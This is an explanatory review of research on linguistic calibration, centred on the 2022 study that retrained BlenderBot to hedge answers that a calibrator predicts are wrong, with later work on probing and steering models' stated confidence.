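# Linguistic calibration: matching a chatbot's expressed confidence to its accuracy

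## What is linguistic calibration, and how far was BlenderBot from it?

Linguistic calibration is the agreement between how sure a chatbot's answers sound and how often they are correct. The term goes back to a 2022 paper by Mielke, Szlam and colleagues. *Reducing Conversational Agents’ Overconfidence Through Linguistic Calibration* first gives an example from BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook (now Meta). Asked whether a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of stone is heavier, BlenderBot answered, "Feathers, because they are heavier than a kilogram of any other material." The answer is false, but its wording expresses no doubt.

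Four researchers at Facebook AI Research and Johns Hopkins University first posted the work as a preprint in December 2020, under the title *Linguistic calibration through metacognition*. The journal *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* published the revised paper in August 2022. Its new title mentioned overconfidence instead of metacognition, the knowledge about one's own knowledge that might reduce it.

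### Definitions

Linguistic confidence is how sure an answer sounds from its wording. An answer that begins with "Obviously" sounds much more confident than one that begins with "I'm not sure, but". This confidence need not reflect anything inside the model, because a chatbot that learns from forum comments can pick up a confident manner much as it picks up slang. Linguistic calibration is how well the confidence expressed in a chatbot's answers matches their accuracy.

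Probabilistic calibration is the older idea, and it applies to numbers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, studied classifiers that attach a confidence score to each prediction. These scores are calibrated if 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The condition is Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C, where C is the confidence and Z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Researchers measure how far a model falls short by sorting its answers into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, with more weight on fuller bins. The result is the expected calibration error, which is zero at best. Linguistic calibration cannot be measured as precisely, because words like "Obviously" have no agreed percentage. A test can only check whether confident-sounding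 answers are mostly right and doubtful-sounding ones mostly wrong.

Neither kind of calibration guarantees discrimination, which is how well a confidence signal separates correct answers from incorrect ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60 out of 100 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell which 40 answers to distrust. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A perfect signal scores 1, while this model scores 0.5, the same as random guessing. A chatbot that began every reply with "I'm not sure, but" would also give users no way to tell which answers to distrust.

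A model could also fail in the opposite way, by giving 99% confidence to each correct answer and 95% to each incorrect one. It would rank the answers perfectly, but its confidence would be far too high. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes both cases and concludes that ranking and calibration are logically independent. A fair assessment of BlenderBot therefore has to consider both.

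### Why hedge instead of declining to answer?

In 2020, Kamath, Jia and Liang trained question-answering models to abstain on questions they were likely to get wrong. Mielke and colleagues instead wanted the chatbot to keep answering, with wording that better reflected its chances of being right. Much of their argument is that people overlook or forget general instructions about what a chatbot is fit for, whereas a hedge appears in the answer it qualifies. They also argue that calibration would still be useful if chatbots became perfectly accurate on facts, because some questions have no known answer and others depend on context the chatbot cannot know.

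Mielke and colleagues draw the principle behind this from the philosopher of language Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice argues that conversation works because speakers can expect certain things of one another. His maxim of quality is that speakers should try to make their contributions true, saying neither what they believe to be false nor what they lack adequate evidence for. Mielke and colleagues extend the maxim to require that a speaker also be truthful about what it knows. If a system has information that can predict whether its answer is likely to be correct, its wording should convey that information.

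A passage in Grice fits the problem even better, though it concerns human speakers. He describes a clash in which a speaker can't be as informative as the listener needs without going beyond the evidence. The speaker can avoid both staying silent and overstating the evidence by saying "I think it's X, but I'm not sure," which shares the guess and marks it as one.

A model that abstains when it is unsure can withhold many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulate a model that errs on 25% of questions and has a well-calibrated confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71, which they consider typical of published results. To reduce its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model has to discard 52% of its correct answers. Hedging keeps those answers available but leaves the reader to decide what to do with them, and it helps only if the model hedges wrong answers more often than right ones.

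### The test

Roller, Dinan and colleagues released BlenderBot, a family of chatbots, with their 2020 paper *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*. The three versions have 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The researchers first trained them to write the next comment in a Reddit thread, using 1.5 billion examples, and then trained them on conversations chosen to bring out personality, empathy and knowledge. Mielke and colleagues used the 2.7-billion-parameter version with its recommended settings, which they call the vanilla model. It was not the best of the family at facts, but they chose it because human raters had found it the most engaging, which made it the version people would most realistically talk to.

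One of the recommended settings requires every reply to be at least 20 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Roller and colleagues adopted the rule because raters who compared conversations found the 20-token version more engaging than an unconstrained one, by 83% to 17%. The average reply grew from 9.5 tokens to 21.3, so replies often ended soon after reaching the minimum. A bare "I don't know" is too short, and the vanilla model tends instead to produce "I don't know, but I know that…" followed by another claim, which makes it hard to say how much doubt the reply as a whole expresses.

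The questions came from TriviaQA, a large public trivia dataset that includes documents for looking up the answers. Mielke and colleagues removed the documents so that the chatbot had to rely on what it had learned in training, a format known as closed-book question answering. They chose TriviaQA over two well-known alternatives because one has a narrower range of answers and the other consists of search queries, which are not properly grammatical questions. After merging and cleaning, they had 76,523 questions for training and 9,961 for validation, each with a list of acceptable answers.

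Such lists can include odd entries and omit plausible answers. For a question about the name of the tool used to sharpen a knife, the expected answer is "steel". The accepted variants, which come from Wikipedia, include "Titanic steel" and "Steel in Africa" but not "whetstone", which was BlenderBot's answer. Two of the three people who graded that reply marked it wrong and one marked it correct. All three judged that it expressed some doubt, although its wording contains none.

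### How people and programs labelled the replies

Human annotators labeled a reply off-topic (OT) if it didn't acknowledge the question at all. They gave every other reply two labels, one for linguistic confidence and one for correctness. The confidence labels were DK (admits not knowing), LO (expresses doubt) and HI (answers confidently). The correctness labels were RIGHT, EXTRA (a right answer with something added), WRONG and OTHER (none of these). These finer grades of correctness were meant to guide the annotators. The analysis counted RIGHT and EXTRA as correct, and WRONG and OTHER as incorrect.

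Annotators agreed much more often about a reply's correctness than about its linguistic confidence. On a validation set of 2,000 replies, each labeled by three annotators, all three gave the same two-way correctness label 94.35% of the time. They were unanimous about linguistic confidence on only 43.60% of replies, though at least two of the three agreed on 97.60%. Much of the disagreement was probably between DK and LO, because a reply like "I don't know, but I know that…" could fit either label. The distinction between HI and the other labels is more reliable, and the paper's main results use it.

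Human labels cost money, and training needs tens of thousands of examples, so the researchers also built two automatic labellers. The correctness labeller uses string matching to check whether any accepted answer appears in the reply. By the human labels, 85% of the replies it marked correct were correct (a precision of 0.85), and it found 91% of the correct replies (a recall of 0.91). For linguistic confidence, they trained a classifier on 2,000 annotated replies, starting from BERT, a pre-trained model for analysing text. It identified HI replies with 0.90 precision and 0.97 recall but had difficulty telling DK from LO, as the annotators did.

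These scores are good enough for producing training data in bulk, which is mainly how the researchers used the labellers. They would be a weaker basis for the headline results. BlenderBot rarely answers correctly, so if 15% of the replies marked correct are actually wrong, its measured accuracy could shift noticeably. For the final evaluation, the researchers returned to human annotators, with three for each of 5,000 test questions.

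### What the test found

The vanilla BlenderBot model answered 4.8% of the test questions correctly. It answered 29.45% of them confidently, but only about 14% of those confident answers were correct. Its linguistic calibration was very poor because it was overconfident.

When BlenderBot committed to an answer, its discrimination seems to have been very weak, and its tone was almost no help in judging whether the answer was correct. Across all replies, confident (HI) ones were correct about 14% of the time, LO ones 2.3% and DK ones 0.3%, which is the desired order. But much of that difference comes from replies that gave no gradable answer, which annotators labeled OTHER. These made up 89% of LO replies and 97% of DK replies, but 34% of HI replies. For example, when asked how many von Trapp children there were in *The Sound of Music*, the vanilla model replied that it wasn't sure, but did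 know that the film was based on a novel by James Fenimore Cooper. Excluding OTHER replies, about 16% of LO replies and 18% of HI replies were correct, though the LO figure is rough because it rests on fewer than 200 replies.

The low accuracy is partly due to the choice of chatbot. The vanilla model scored 5.0% on the validation questions. Removing the minimum length and the conversational fine-tuning raised the score to 6.9%, and using the 9.4-billion-parameter size raised it to 8.5%. All three scores are low, and all come from a 2020 chatbot that could not look anything up. Meta's next version, BlenderBot 2, could search the internet, according to the project list of ParlAI, the company's framework for dialogue research.

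Later chatbots have also been overconfident. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, had three small open models answer mathematics questions and state their confidence as a number. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5, and the numbers clustered at the high end for both correct and incorrect answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) likewise reports no clear difference between models' confidence in their correct answers and in their incorrect ones.

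BlenderBot answered only 4.8% of questions correctly, which limited how its calibration could be improved. If it had hedged every reply, it would have been right to doubt about 95% of them. Even with a perfect predictor of its own errors, it could have been both confident and correct on only about one question in twenty, but it sounded confident on nearly one in three. Any fix that didn't change what it knew therefore had to make most of its confident answers sound less confident.

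## Can a system tell when its answer is probably wrong?

BlenderBot's wording was a poor guide to its accuracy, so Mielke and colleagues looked for a better one. They trained a calibrator, a separate classifier that estimates the probability that a reply is correct. Its only input is the numbers that BlenderBot computes while processing the question and producing the reply, so it has no access to the accepted answers.

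### How the calibrator works

BlenderBot consists of an encoder, which processes the question, and a decoder, which produces the reply token by token. Both compute a hidden state for every token, a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The calibrator turns these lists into one probability:

1. A linear layer converts each hidden state into 256 weighted sums. A function called GELU then leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and pushes negative ones toward zero.
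2. Max pooling keeps the highest value that any token reached in each of the 256 positions, so a question and reply of any length become a single list of 256 numbers.
3. A small network, made of two linear layers with GELU between them, turns that list into two scores, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect".
4. A standard formula (softmax) converts the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

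The researchers trained on 50,000 TriviaQA questions and BlenderBot's replies, with correctness labels from string matching. They used 2,000 human-labeled replies to decide when to stop training and another 2,000 to choose the settings.

A classifier trained this way can use any pattern that separates right answers from wrong ones. Some patterns might reflect what BlenderBot had learned about the topic, while others might only reflect that certain kinds of question are hard.

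### How good were its predictions?

The first measure, expected calibration error (ECE), has this formula:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, out of N in total, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the bin's accuracy and confidence. Most researchers use the average confidence in the bin for conf(b), but Mielke and colleagues use the bin's midpoint. With 20 equal bins, the calibrator's ECE on the test questions was 0.018, so its probabilities were off by about two percentage points on average.

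The second measure, average negative log-likelihood (NLL), scores every prediction separately:

NLL = −(1/N) Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted probability that the answer is correct, and y is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. A prediction of 70% gives a loss of 0.36 if the answer is correct and 1.20 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The calibrator's NLL was 0.165.

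Both numbers need a baseline, which Mielke and colleagues don't give but which is easy to calculate. BlenderBot's accuracy on the test was 4.8%, so a program could ignore the question and the reply and always predict a 4.8% chance of a right answer. Its ECE would be zero by the usual formula and 0.023 by the midpoint version, about as good as the calibrator's, even though it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its NLL would be about 0.193. The calibrator's NLL is about 14% lower, so the calibrator learned something about which answers were right, but the gain is modest.

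It also rarely predicted that an answer was right, giving only 28 test answers a probability above one half. The highest was 0.782, for the reply that the pancreas produces insulin. The average prediction for the 28 was 0.61, and annotators marked about half of them correct, but with so few answers that gap could easily be chance. About 230 test answers were correct in all, so a cut-off at one half would have picked out only about one in sixteen of them.

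Some of the 28 replies were plainly wrong. The calibrator gave 0.732 to the reply that Darth Vader's son is Anakin Skywalker, who is Darth Vader himself, and 0.536 to one that put Pearl Harbor in Pennsylvania. Another reply was labeled correct even though half of it is false. Asked which city The White Stripes and Kid Rock come from, BlenderBot answered that The White Stripes are from Jacksonville, Florida, and Kid Rock is from Detroit. Both are from Detroit, but annotators marked the reply correct, presumably because it contains the expected answer, and the calibrator gave it 0.727. Even a calibrator that predicted these labels perfectly would sometimes give high scores to replies containing false statements.

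### Did the predictions depend on BlenderBot's internals?

The 2020 preprint presented the calibrator as evidence about metacognition. If BlenderBot's hidden states predict its errors, the model may contain information about how likely it is to be wrong that its wording does not express. Mielke and colleagues tested how much the hidden states mattered by training calibrators with less input. One used only the encoder's states, which represent the question, and another used only the decoder's states, which the model computes as it produces the reply. They also fine-tuned BERT, the text-analysis model they had used to label confidence, to predict correctness from words alone.

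| What the prediction is based on | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always 4.8%; calculated here for comparison) | 0.023 | 0.193 |
| Encoder states (question only) | 0.0061 | 0.1802 |
| Decoder states | 0.0145 | 0.1628 |
| Encoder and decoder states (the calibrator used) | 0.0176 | 0.1650 |
| Words alone (BERT) | 0.0156 | 0.1635 |

Of the four trained predictors, the question-only version has the best ECE but the worst NLL, which shows that ECE can be misleading when almost every answer is wrong. Measured by NLL, the question-only version achieves about half of the calibrator's improvement over the constant prediction. BERT does slightly better than the calibrator, without access to BlenderBot's hidden states.

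Because BERT, an outside program, can predict the errors just as well from the text, successful prediction is no evidence that BlenderBot "knows" what it doesn't know. BERT may have learned which questions BlenderBot tends to get wrong. It was also trained on a large amount of text, so it may sometimes have recognised a wrong answer. BlenderBot's hidden states may still contain extra information about its ignorance, but this experiment gives no reason to think they contain more than the text does.

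Mielke and colleagues reach a similar view of the BERT result. In a separate analysis of short word sequences, they had found that questions starting with "Who" or "Which" were more likely to get wrong answers. They suggest that some kinds of question are inherently hard for the chatbot, and that BERT can detect this along with less obvious trends. They still argue that the calibrator uses more interesting internal information, because its 28 most confident predictions don't seem to share a surface pattern. That is weak evidence compared with BERT's score, and 12 of the 28 questions do ask for a place. However, the source of the signal hardly matters for their practical aim of deciding when a chatbot should hedge, since BERT's estimate can be used for this as well as any other.

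### Do newer models hold more information than the question does?

Later experiments give stronger evidence that a model's internal states contain information about whether its answer will be right. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) tested whether a classifier could predict, before a model began reasoning step by step, whether the model would reach the right answer. A classifier that used the model's hidden states beat a BERT baseline on all six datasets.

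Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, help explain why BERT did so well in 2022. They recorded the model's hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model answered. They then took the difference between the average state for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the average for those it got wrong. This difference is a direction, and a new question scores higher the further its hidden state lies along it. For comparison, they trained outside predictors on a numerical summary of the question's text, with no information from the model itself.

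On TriviaQA, an outside predictor was slightly better, much as BERT had been. But when the researchers applied predictors trained on TriviaQA to questions about people's birth years, the countries of cities and Olympic medals, the internal direction beat the best alternative by 4 to 22 points of AUROC (on a 100-point scale). An outside predictor may learn to recognize hard TriviaQA questions, which is of little use elsewhere, while the hidden states seem to contain more general information. Mielke and colleagues trained and tested only on TriviaQA, so they could not have seen this difference.

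The internal signal has limits too. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that no method predicted success well on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that linear predictors also perform worse when a model reasons at length. For the open model GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, AUROC was 0.64 with a linear predictor and 0.76 with a non-linear one. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a better result for programming. The hidden state before the first token predicted, with an AUROC of 0.881, whether code would pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, but it is a much easier baseline to beat than BERT.

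### Why doesn't the information reach the stated confidence?

If a model's hidden states carry information about its accuracy, the model could in principle use it when stating its confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that this information and the stated confidence are largely separate inside the model. They studied open Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times and took the share of correct answers as its accuracy on that question. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, to predict this accuracy before the model began to answer.

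In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with binned accuracy at r = 0.80 and explained up to 55% of the variation on held-out questions. A second probe, which predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating, explained up to 85%. Each probe defines a direction in the space of hidden states, so Miao and Ungar could compare the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the direction that tracked accuracy had almost nothing in common with the one that tracked stated confidence.

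Two directions can be at right angles even when the wider sets of features around them overlap, so Miao and Ungar also removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence. The accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power. But the separation isn't complete. When they built the directions from differences between averages instead, the similarity reached +0.26 in one layer. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same response. Under that prompt, the hidden states typical of high stated confidence tended to point away from those typical of high accuracy. They call this the reasoning contamination effect.

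Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar disconnect with a different method in *Wired for Overconfidence*. They had two 3-billion-parameter models answer a question and then rate their confidence in the answer. In one test, they replaced confident wrong answers from Qwen2.5-3B with other answers before the model gave its rating. Substituting the true answer lowered the model's preference for high ratings by 8.50 points on an internal scale, and substituting another plausible but wrong answer lowered it by 7.71. The rating seemed to depend on whether the answer was the model's original one, and very little on whether it was true.

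### Reading the estimate and adjusting the words

Miao and Ungar used their finding to correct the confidence that models state. Like the 2022 system, their method has one part that estimates accuracy and another that changes the expressed confidence to match. Unlike that system, it produces a number and makes its estimate before the model answers.

The probe first predicts how likely the model is to answer the question correctly, and this prediction becomes the target. A steering vector, which is a list of numbers, is then added to the model's hidden states while it states its confidence. To build the vector, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence on each question under 11 different prompts, some urging caution and others boldness. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state for ratings below 25% from the average for ratings above 75%, then averaged the differences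 over all questions. Because each comparison stays within one question, the vector should capture a change in expressed confidence rather than in difficulty.

Adding more of the vector raises the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowers it. Miao and Ungar used a separate set of questions to measure how much each strength changed the stated confidence, which let them look up the strength needed for any target. They then adjusted the confidence for each new question separately. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, ECE fell from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points for Mistral-7B, from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B.

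ECE can fall sharply without a model getting better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, though. Zhao and colleagues tried a standard correction called Platt scaling, which only rescales the ratings a model has already given. It reduced one model's ECE from 0.568 to 0.008, slightly better than their own interventions inside the network. Miao and Ungar's method also improved the Brier score, the average squared error of the stated confidence, which penalises poor discrimination as well as poor calibration. But they don't compare that score with the score from a constant prediction at each model's average accuracy, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones and how much from lowering confidence on all questions.

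They also don't compare their probe with a baseline like BERT that predicts accuracy from the question's text, so the probe may partly be measuring how hard a question looks. That could weaken their conclusion that miscalibration is a failure to read out knowledge the model already has. They tested only small models and questions with checkable answers. The method also needs a separate pass to produce the confidence rating, and the reported confidence is an average over 50 generated ratings, which would take a lot of computation in a chatbot.

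### How much can any confidence signal achieve?

Better readout can only help as far as the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, and AUROC measures that separation. Mielke and colleagues report no AUROC for their calibrator, so its discrimination can't be compared directly with later work. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results for newer models and found that AUROC values cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. One method averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies.

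To show what such values mean in practice, they simulated a model that abstains. They generated 25,000 artificial answers and gave the right ones higher confidence on average, but with a large overlap. They then adjusted the scores until calibration was almost perfect, so that any remaining problem had to come from discrimination. Limiting errors to 5% of all questions meant losing 52% of the correct answers at an AUROC of 0.71 and about 28% at 0.85. The loss became negligible (below 5%) only at 0.95 or more, which they say no published method reaches on knowledge-intensive tasks. Even the 5% error target is generous because it counts errors as a share of all questions, and about one in eight of the answers the model still gave would be wrong.

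Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may lack the information to separate truth from error perfectly, citing as evidence that probes transfer poorly between tasks. They acknowledge the opposing view that models have this information but better probes are needed to extract it. The gains from non-linear predictors and the high score on code partly support that view, but neither result concerns factual questions.

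By the same arithmetic, a chatbot with the simulated signal would have to hedge half of its correct answers to bring confident errors down to 5% of questions.

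## How was the wording controlled, and what did the gain cost?

The calibrator only produces a probability. To express that probability in words, Mielke and colleagues retrained BlenderBot to set its tone according to a control token, a marker in the model's input. The three tokens correspond to the three confidence labels. DK is for an admission of ignorance, LO for an answer with some doubt and HI for a confident answer.

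In the full system, called the calibrator-controlled chatbot, the vanilla model answers first. The calibrator estimates the chance that this answer is right, and the retrained model then rewrites it to express a level of confidence that matches the estimate.

The lab had already tried such tokens. *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* (Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of making a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot reply in one of 217 styles, such as "curious" or "casual". One method retrieved an existing reply and had the model restyle it. Another left the model's weights unchanged and used a style classifier to adjust its internal activations several times before each new token. The simplest added the style's name to the conversation and fine-tuned the model on examples labelled this way. This method matched the target styles best and produced replies much faster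 than adjusting activations did.

The drawback of these tokens is that they reduce the calibrator's probability, which can take any value from 0 to 1, to three tones at most.

### Stage 1: teaching the tones

For the first round of fine-tuning, the researchers collected the vanilla model's replies to 25,000 TriviaQA training questions. Their automatic labeller marked each reply as DK, LO or HI. The model then learned to produce each reply from the question and the matching token, while continuing to train on its original conversation data.

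The researchers discarded every reply that was off-topic or wrong. Accuracy was about 5%, so only around 1,250 of the 25,000 examples can have remained. Few of those would have been hedged, because most of the vanilla model's right answers were confident. They therefore repeated examples until the mix of labels matched that of the validation replies.

After this stage the model could change its tone, but it often changed the answer too. When the researchers asked for confident replies to questions that the vanilla model had answered correctly, only 56.81% of the answers were still correct.

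### Stage 2: keeping the answer

The second round added the vanilla model's reply and a content token to the model's input. The target was the reply the stage 1 model had given to the same question with the same confidence token. The content token was SAME if the vanilla and stage 1 replies were both correct, and DIFF if only one was. The researchers discarded pairs in which both were wrong.

Correctness is a simple proxy here for whether two replies agree. Two right answers to a trivia question nearly always name the same thing, but wrong answers may have nothing in common. The finished system always sets the content token to SAME, which marks that the model should change the tone but keep the answer.

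With this addition, 88.46% of the vanilla model's correct answers stayed correct when the researchers used the HI token to ask for a confident reply, up from 56.81%. This figure covers only correct answers, and the paper gives no comparable figure for the LO token, which the finished system uses for nearly every question. The training data also contained no examples of a wrong answer being reworded and kept, although about 95% of the answers the system had to reword were wrong.

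Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) later avoided this gap in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. They built their training examples by adding a hedge to whatever the model had already answered, right or wrong. On three question sets, the accuracy of their 13-billion-parameter model fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

### How well did the tokens work?

The model followed the tone requests almost every time. Annotators judged 96.27% of the HI replies to be confident, and they judged 98.79% of the DK replies and 99.12% of the LO replies to be something other than confident. The retraining did little damage to ordinary conversation. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose by less than one point on the original tasks. The researchers had picked this version of BlenderBot because people found it engaging, but they report no engagingness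 ratings for the retrained version.

DK and LO hardly differed in practice. The paper prints replies to two randomly chosen questions under all three tokens, and both times the DK and LO replies are identical.

One of the two is the question about the von Trapp children, which the vanilla model had answered with an irrelevant remark about James Fenimore Cooper. The DK and LO replies expressed uncertainty but still presented it as a known fact that there were eight children in the film, when there were seven. The HI reply, generated to sound confident, gave the same wrong number and also listed Sally Hemings, Sally Field and Johnny Depp among the children. None of the three tokens preserved the original content, because the original reply contained no answer.

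The other question asked for the only British medal winner at the 2010 Winter Olympics. The vanilla model named Michael Phelps, an American swimmer, and the HI version gave the same reply word for word. The hedged version also named Phelps, but began with "I'm not sure, but I do know that". Annotators would probably count that as doubt, though a reader could reasonably take the second half as a firm claim.

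### From a probability to a token

To choose the token, Mielke and colleagues set two thresholds on the calibrator's probability, one between DK and LO and one between LO and HI. They tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.025 on the first 1,000 test questions and kept the pair that gave the highest accuracy among confident answers. They left those questions out of the final results.

The search set the thresholds at 0 and 0.375. Any answer with a probability above 0.375 gets HI and every other answer gets LO. No probability is below 0, so the system never requests DK, although annotators still labeled some of its replies DK. The search scored only confident answers, so the threshold between DK and LO had almost no effect on the score.

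Choosing the threshold this way also gave no credit for keeping many confident answers. A threshold that left 10, 6 of them right, would have beaten one that left 100, 50 of them right. The choice relied on little data, because at the rate seen in the final test, only about 19 of the 1,000 tuning questions would have received a confident answer.

The paper's frogmouth example shows the whole sequence. When asked what type of animal a frogmouth is, the vanilla model replied, "Frogmouths are a type of amphisbaenia that live in freshwater." A frogmouth is a bird, whereas amphisbaenians are burrowing reptiles, most of them legless. The paper does not give the calibrator's estimate for this reply, but the hedged result implies it was at most 0.375. The retrained model then received the question, the first reply, LO and SAME, and produced "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of freshwater fish."

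The tone now suits a wrong answer, but the answer has changed from a reptile to a fish despite the SAME token, a weakness one would expect from the stage 2 training data. Mielke and colleagues say they picked this example by hand, along with one about a garron (a small horse). In the garron example, the model kept its wrong answer, a lizard, and added that Garron is also a town in France.

### The main result

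The final test used 3,793 questions. The vanilla model's confident answers were correct 13.7% of the time, compared with 38.9% for the calibrator-controlled chatbot's. Overall accuracy went from 4.8% to 5.1%, not a statistically significant change. Off-topic replies fell from 91 to 7.

The percentages hide how few confident answers remained. The published paper counts how many replies moved from each confidence label to each other label, and Mielke and colleagues gave the accuracy for each label in their preprint. Together they allow the approximate counts to be calculated here:

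| | Vanilla model | Calibrator-controlled chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | 146 | 28 |
| Confident and wrong | 916 | 44 |
| Not confident, correct | 37 | 165 |
| Not confident, wrong | 2,694 | 3,556 |
| All confident answers | 1,062 | 72 |

Confident errors fell by 95%, from about 24% of all questions to about 1%. That is a large gain for a user who might believe whatever the chatbot states confidently. But most correct answers now sound doubtful too. The calibrator-controlled chatbot stated only about 15% of its correct answers confidently, compared with about 80% for the vanilla model.

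The calibrator did more than make the chatbot hedge more often. If the system had kept 72 of the original confident answers at random, about 10 would have been correct instead of 28. Confident answers clearly became more accurate, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for 28 correct out of 72 (by Wilson's method) runs from 28% to 50%.

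Across all replies, tone became a worse guide to correctness, with AUROC falling from about 0.77 to 0.57 when HI was treated as confident and everything else as doubtful. Most of the vanilla model's apparent advantage came from its hedged non-answers. Among replies that gave a gradable answer, tone became a slightly better guide, with AUROC rising from about 0.53 to 0.56.

Accuracy by label shows the benefit more clearly. The vanilla model's gradable answers were almost equally accurate whether confident or LO. After the change, about 43% of the confident answers and 13% of the LO ones were correct, though the first figure is based on only 54 replies. A confident tone from the new chatbot is therefore informative, but it is so rare that tone doesn't help readers judge most answers.

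Current models have nearly the reverse problem of hedging too little. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions and recorded the hedges the models used without being asked. Half of the prompts deliberately left out a necessary piece of information, which raised the error rate. Unhedged answers were wrong 40.2% of the time and hedged ones 64.0%, and the wording distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56. The models hedged only about a quarter of their wrong answers, whereas the calibrator-controlled chatbot hedged almost everything, so in both cases most right and wrong answers sound alike.

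The paper reports that the calibrator-controlled chatbot repeated, word for word, 61.65% of the answers that the vanilla model had given confidently and correctly. This does not fit the counts above, because it would be about 90 answers, and only 60 of the vanilla model's confident replies remained confident. The figure may describe the retrained model with HI forced on every question.

### Would a fixed tone have done as well?

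Mielke and colleagues also tested the retrained model with the same token for every question, which removes the calibrator's influence:

| Setting | Share of replies judged confident | Accuracy of confident replies | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla model | 28.0% | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Always DK | 0.8% | 19.4% | not given |
| Always LO | 0.7% | 22.2% | not given |
| Always HI | 96.5% | 7.9% | 7.7% |
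| Calibrator chooses | 1.9% | 38.9% | 5.1% |

Always using the LO token, with no calibrator, raises the accuracy of confident replies from 13.7% to 22.2%. Only about 27 replies sounded confident even though the token was meant to produce doubt, and six of them were correct. The paper reports the difference between 22.2% and 38.9% as highly significant. With counts this small, an ordinary comparison of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the calibrator's advantage over a fixed LO token is less secure than its advantage over the vanilla model.

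The calibrator-controlled chatbot has a firmer advantage in the number of correct answers it states confidently: 28, against six.

In the HI setting, which forces it to sound confident, the retrained model answered 7.7% of questions correctly, or about 290. This was the only fixed setting with significantly higher overall accuracy than the vanilla model. The calibrator-controlled chatbot, which uses the same retrained model, answered 193 correctly. Letting the calibrator choose the tone therefore lost about a third of the correct answers the model could have produced, which the comparison with the vanilla model doesn't show.

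A likely reason is that a confident reply has to commit to an answer, as in the von Trapp example, while a doubtful one can make a related remark instead. The aim was to hedge and still answer, but most of the calibrator-controlled chatbot's hedged replies did not answer the question: annotators labelled 69% of its LO replies OTHER. Always using HI would not have been a well-calibrated alternative, because it would have produced about 3,370 confident errors.

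### Is 39% accurate enough to sound confident?

By the ordinary meaning of the words, the chatbot expressed more confidence than its accuracy justified. Eikema and colleagues matched phrases to probabilities using research on how people interpret them. In their scheme, "certain" applies only above 90%, while 30% to 40% corresponds to "somewhat doubtful". Even 50%, the top of the confidence interval, corresponds only to "possible".

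A chatbot whose firm statements are wrong three times in five is still overconfident when it makes them, even if it makes far fewer than before. Readers may not correct for this. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that people tended to overestimate the accuracy of newer models' answers when these came with the models' default explanations.

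Mielke and colleagues acknowledge that confident answers are "still often incorrect" and that better calibration does not make such models fit for most uses beyond entertainment and research, because their accuracy stays low and many other problems remain. They describe having fewer confident answers as a necessary side effect when a chatbot is so often wrong.

Low accuracy explains only part of the loss. A perfect predictor would still have cut the confident answers from 1,062 to about 190, all of them correct. Instead they fell to 72, of which 44 were wrong, because the calibrator was poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the threshold was chosen without regard to how many correct answers it would hedge.

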